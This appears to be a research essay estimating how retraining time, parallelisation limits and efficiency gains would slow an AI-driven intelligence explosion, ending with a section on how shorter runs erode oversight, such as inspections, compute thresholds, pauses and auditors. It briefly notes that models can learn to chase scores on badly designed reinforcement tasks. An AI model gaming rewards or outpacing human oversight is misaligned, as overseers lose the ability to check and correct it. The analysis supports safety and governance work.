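Here r is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, and p is how many times the pace doubles when parallel research labour doubles. With p = 0.3 and r = 2.5, software has to double 5.6 times, which Forethought rounds to five. But 2.5 is roughly the median r only among cases in which progress accelerates. The overall median is 1.2, which gives 20 doublings, and one more hardly matters. In about 40% of cases r is below 1 and progress slows down with or without retraining.

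One extra doubling is probably too few. Forethought measures software by how much useful research the AI systems can do, and estimates that a twofold gain in training efficiency, if used to train a better model, is worth about two doublings on that scale. Halving the length of a run uses up such a gain, so the number of doublings should rise from five to seven, and each doubling of the pace should take 40% longer instead of 20%.

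When Forethought added retraining to its simulations, using the one-doubling rule, the results barely changed. The chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without, and the chance of ten years of progress within one year was 19% with retraining and 17% without. Retraining does not lower these chances because, under the rule, runs get shorter as progress speeds up but can also get longer as it slows, which makes the slowdown gentler.

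### Simulations with 100-day and 30-day runs

Davidson also built two spreadsheet models, which gave much longer delays. Both begin just after a developer has used 1e29 FLOP over 100 days to train the first AI system able to do all AI research. In the model without retraining, all the compute used for training then goes to research, and every improvement takes effect at once. In the other, half goes to research and half keeps training the AI system, with each new FLOP counting for more as the algorithms improve. If the AI workforce stayed as it was on the first day, software would double in about 35 days, roughly ten times faster than today.

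In the equations, an explosion ends when software becomes infinitely good, and the table gives the number of months until that point. A real explosion would reach some limit earlier.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 100 days | First run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

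With 100-day runs, retraining makes the process about three times as long, and Davidson concludes that it takes more than ten months unless the inputs are very extreme. With 30-day runs, retraining makes it about twice as long, and it usually takes more than seven months.

Much of this delay comes from sharing chips between research and training rather than from waiting for a run to end. Giving half the chips to training halves the research effort, which would double the time even if retraining were instantaneous. Sharing chips therefore accounts for almost all of the twofold delay with 30-day runs.

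The spreadsheets and the five-to-six argument differ because they start from different run lengths. In the spreadsheets, runs still take 100 days when AI research is already going ten times faster than today. In the five-to-six argument, developers have been shortening their runs all along, so a 100-day run would already be down to ten days by then. Davidson thinks the spreadsheets are the better guide if AI takes over research suddenly, and the five-to-six argument if it does so gradually.

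Evidence so far doesn't show developers preparing in this way. Epoch AI found that the largest runs were getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and gw (2026) says in the forum thread *gw's Shortform* that outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months. But many models are much smaller. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 1e26 FLOP. The illustrative cluster could do that much computation in under 12 days.

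### How many halvings fit

Davidson's argument depends on developers being able to parallelise training sufficiently. On a fixed cluster, this means keeping the same chips busy as the training job shrinks. The illustrative run starts with some room, because a step of 25 million tokens takes 2.5 seconds of arithmetic, and Min's simulations suggest that a step could take as little as 0.56 seconds.

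How long that room lasts depends on what reduces the computation needed for training. If a better method reaches the same quality with a smaller model, each step takes less arithmetic but the number of steps stays the same. If it needs less text, the run takes fewer steps, and each still has plenty of arithmetic. The next table assumes 25 million tokens per batch, or the critical batch size from Zhang and colleagues' law once that is smaller.

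| What shrinks as training gets cheaper | Halvings before steps reach 0.56 seconds | Pretraining time at that point |
|---|---|---|
| The model only | 2.2 | 26 days |
| Model and text equally | 4.3 | 5.8 days |
| The text only | 7.6 | 14 hours |

The middle row is the most natural case, since developers usually scale model size and training text together. The last row is hard to believe because it leaves the model with less than one token of text per parameter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula allows steps of about 0.3 seconds, which adds one or two halvings to each row. Latency would not determine the run's length until about the 19th halving.

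Runs can keep getting shorter after they reach the sequential limit, because efficiency gains lower the limit too. When the model and the amount of text shrink together, halving the compute cuts the number of steps by a factor of √2, or 29%. Past the limit, each doubling of efficiency therefore shortens the run by 29% instead of 50%, so halving it takes two doublings. If the batch also has to shrink with the amount of text, as Zhang and colleagues' law implies, halving the run takes nearly four doublings.

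In Davidson's scheme, run length halves each time the pace of progress doubles, so 4.3 halvings allow a 20-fold increase in pace. Forethought's median estimate is that full automation would initially speed up software progress eightfold, which would already use three of those halvings. At the top of its range, 32-fold, the run would have to last 3.6 days, which is shorter than the middle row's limit.

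Runs on larger clusters can be shortened less. A run of 1e29 FLOP in 100 days, the starting point of Davidson's spreadsheets, would need about 12 million of the illustrative accelerators. Zhang and colleagues' law gives a critical batch size of about 200 million tokens for a run on that much text, and each step at that size would last 1.7 seconds. The run could be halved only about twice before steps reached the minimum of 0.56 seconds, which would leave it about three weeks long. Both the batch size and the minimum step time come from much smaller models, so this estimate could easily be off by a halving or two in either direction.

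### The case for a longer delay

Davidson's spreadsheets assume continuous training, which favors an explosion because each new model keeps the benefit of the training done on the old one. A new architecture usually means starting again. Ege Erdil, who wrote the data-movement analysis with David Schneider-Joseph, has made a version of the spreadsheet in which each new model trains from scratch. Forethought's note mentions this version without giving its results, but Davidson's inputs show why the change matters.

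In the 100-day scenario, half the chips perform 5e26 FLOP a day, and by day 60 better algorithms make each FLOP four times as effective. A run started from scratch that day with those algorithms would need 80 days to match the 1.6e29 effective FLOP that the existing model had already reached. By day 200 it would have accumulated 2.8e29 effective FLOP, compared with 1.3e30 under continuous training. This paragraph uses the 13-fold gain by day 200 from Davidson's table, although his text describes a 100-fold gain. A developer could start later with better algorithms, but the existing model would have to do the research in the meantime.

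Reinforcement learning also limits the speedup, because reducing the compute needed for training does little to shorten this stage. If each update waits for the model to finish its attempts, the assumed 1,000 updates of 1,000 seconds take at least 11.6 days on any number of chips. Cutting the illustrative run's pretraining 20-fold, from 116 days to 5.8, would then shorten the total only about sevenfold, from about 128 days to 17. With 10,000 such updates, the total would fall only from about 232 days to 122. A smaller model can write its attempts somewhat faster, and asynchronous updates would avoid most of the wait if they work at this scale.

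On a fixed cluster, cutting a run from 100 days to ten also gives up nine tenths of the training compute. The developer then needs a tenfold efficiency gain just to produce as good a model as the long run would have. Forethought counts a tenfold difference in effective compute as about one year of AI progress at recent rates. Eth and Davidson concede that research might not stay productive enough to make every run shorter than the last.

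Views on the explosion itself differ much more than views on retraining. Forethought expects several further factors of ten in algorithmic improvement, but cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) as doubting that an explosion would bring more than a tenfold gain. A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, so if Erdil and Barnett are right, the process would probably end before pretraining reached its sequential limit, even if the developer used every gain to shorten runs. Nick Bostrom (2014) found a transition to superintelligence within days or weeks plausible, and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) did not rule out seconds. Such speeds are hard to reconcile with training new frontier models, since even the run with a hundredth of the illustrative compute takes 2.5 to 13 days. An explosion that fast would have to come from improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompts and tools.

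### How fast the compute requirement is falling

Davidson's reply depends on steady efficiency gains, and estimates of their rate vary a good deal. In Epoch AI's central estimate, the compute required falls threefold per year, which is enough to halve the length of a run about every eight months. At that rate, the 4.3 halvings in the middle row above would take 2.7 years if the developer put every gain into shorter runs. Under a narrower measure that holds data and model size fixed, the forum post *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* estimates gains of only about 1.6 times a year, or one halving every 1.5 years.

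The NanoGPT speedrun is the closest thing to a direct test of using efficiency gains to shorten training. In this public contest, volunteers race to train a small language model to a fixed quality on fixed hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. That is 33 times faster, or five halvings in about two years. When the evaluation group METR had six models work as agents to improve on the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 each, the best two made the run only about 1% and 1.5% faster.

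METR (2026) warns against reading too much into the contest. The model has 124 million parameters and trains on eight H100s, so improvements to it may not carry over to models a thousand times larger. The record also includes only the ideas that worked.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how well the company's base models predict a fixed sample of its own code, measured by loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

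The compute needed for a given result is not necessarily falling seven times faster, because the trend in loss combines the effects of larger models and better methods. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though he adds that AI made meaningful design contributions to the most recent models. gw similarly suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so a model released around March 2026 combined two years of accumulated research, and several larger runs then caught up on compute. That explanation fits a temporary burst and a lasting change in speed equally well.

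The measurements may also be flawed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though thezvi doubts this.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not measure gains from reinforcement learning. In his examples, reported by IT之家, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss (about 0.904) but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. So from 2023 to late 2025, much of OpenAI's progress came from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that is hardest to speed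 up with more chips. If that continues, reinforcement learning, not pretraining, would be the main obstacle to shorter runs.

Sources also disagree on whether AI is already speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that the cause may instead be large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced this in 2024, and Anthropic's may have done the same a year later. A one-time gain of that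 kind would not compound, so it would not push developers to keep shortening runs.

Pachocki expects more than a one-time gain. He says AI could conceivably produce an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. He also thinks alignment and monitoring work is unlikely to keep up with the full speed this would allow.

### Fewer days for oversight

A shorter run leaves less time to notice a problem and act on it. Inspectors who visit once a month would see the illustrative run three or four times during pretraining, but they would probably miss a 5.8-day run. In the 116 days that one run takes now, a developer could complete 20 of these shorter runs in a row, each producing a model that should be tested. Even a one-week test, which is longer than some testers of o3 had, would take more time than the pretraining.

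Rules based on training compute would also apply to fewer models. After 4.3 halvings, a model as good as the illustrative one would need about 5e25 FLOP, so a rule that applied only above 1e26 FLOP would not cover it. Eth and Davidson make this point about compute-based regulation in general. They propose that companies measure the pace of software progress, disclose it to trusted outsiders, and commit not to exceed some threshold, such as five times the recent pace, without protections, including outside approval of the most important decisions.

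Pachocki instead proposes shared limits based partly on loss, which developers would not cross until they reached stated milestones in understanding and monitoring their models. Loss is practical for short runs because a developer can measure it on every checkpoint with only a forward pass over a fixed text. But a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. According to IT之家, Kaplan also warns that such a limit might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to chase scores.

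Kaplan would add outside auditors inside the company and a delay before the company uses a new frontier model to develop the next one. The delay would do the most to preserve time for oversight because its length does not depend on chip speed. A 30-day delay lengthens a 116-day cycle by about a quarter but makes a cycle with a 5.8-day run about six times as long, so developers with the shortest runs would have the strongest reason to resist it. Forethought's simulations assume no such pause.

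Short runs do have one advantage for safety teams, because stopping one wastes less time. Abandoning a 116-day run near its end wastes months of work on the whole cluster, and managers may hesitate to do it over an ambiguous warning. Abandoning a 5.8-day run wastes less than a week, and retraining to fix a fault takes no longer. The benefit depends on somebody noticing the fault in time, and people are starting to share that job with AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that the company's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 35% of tasks that involve launching them.
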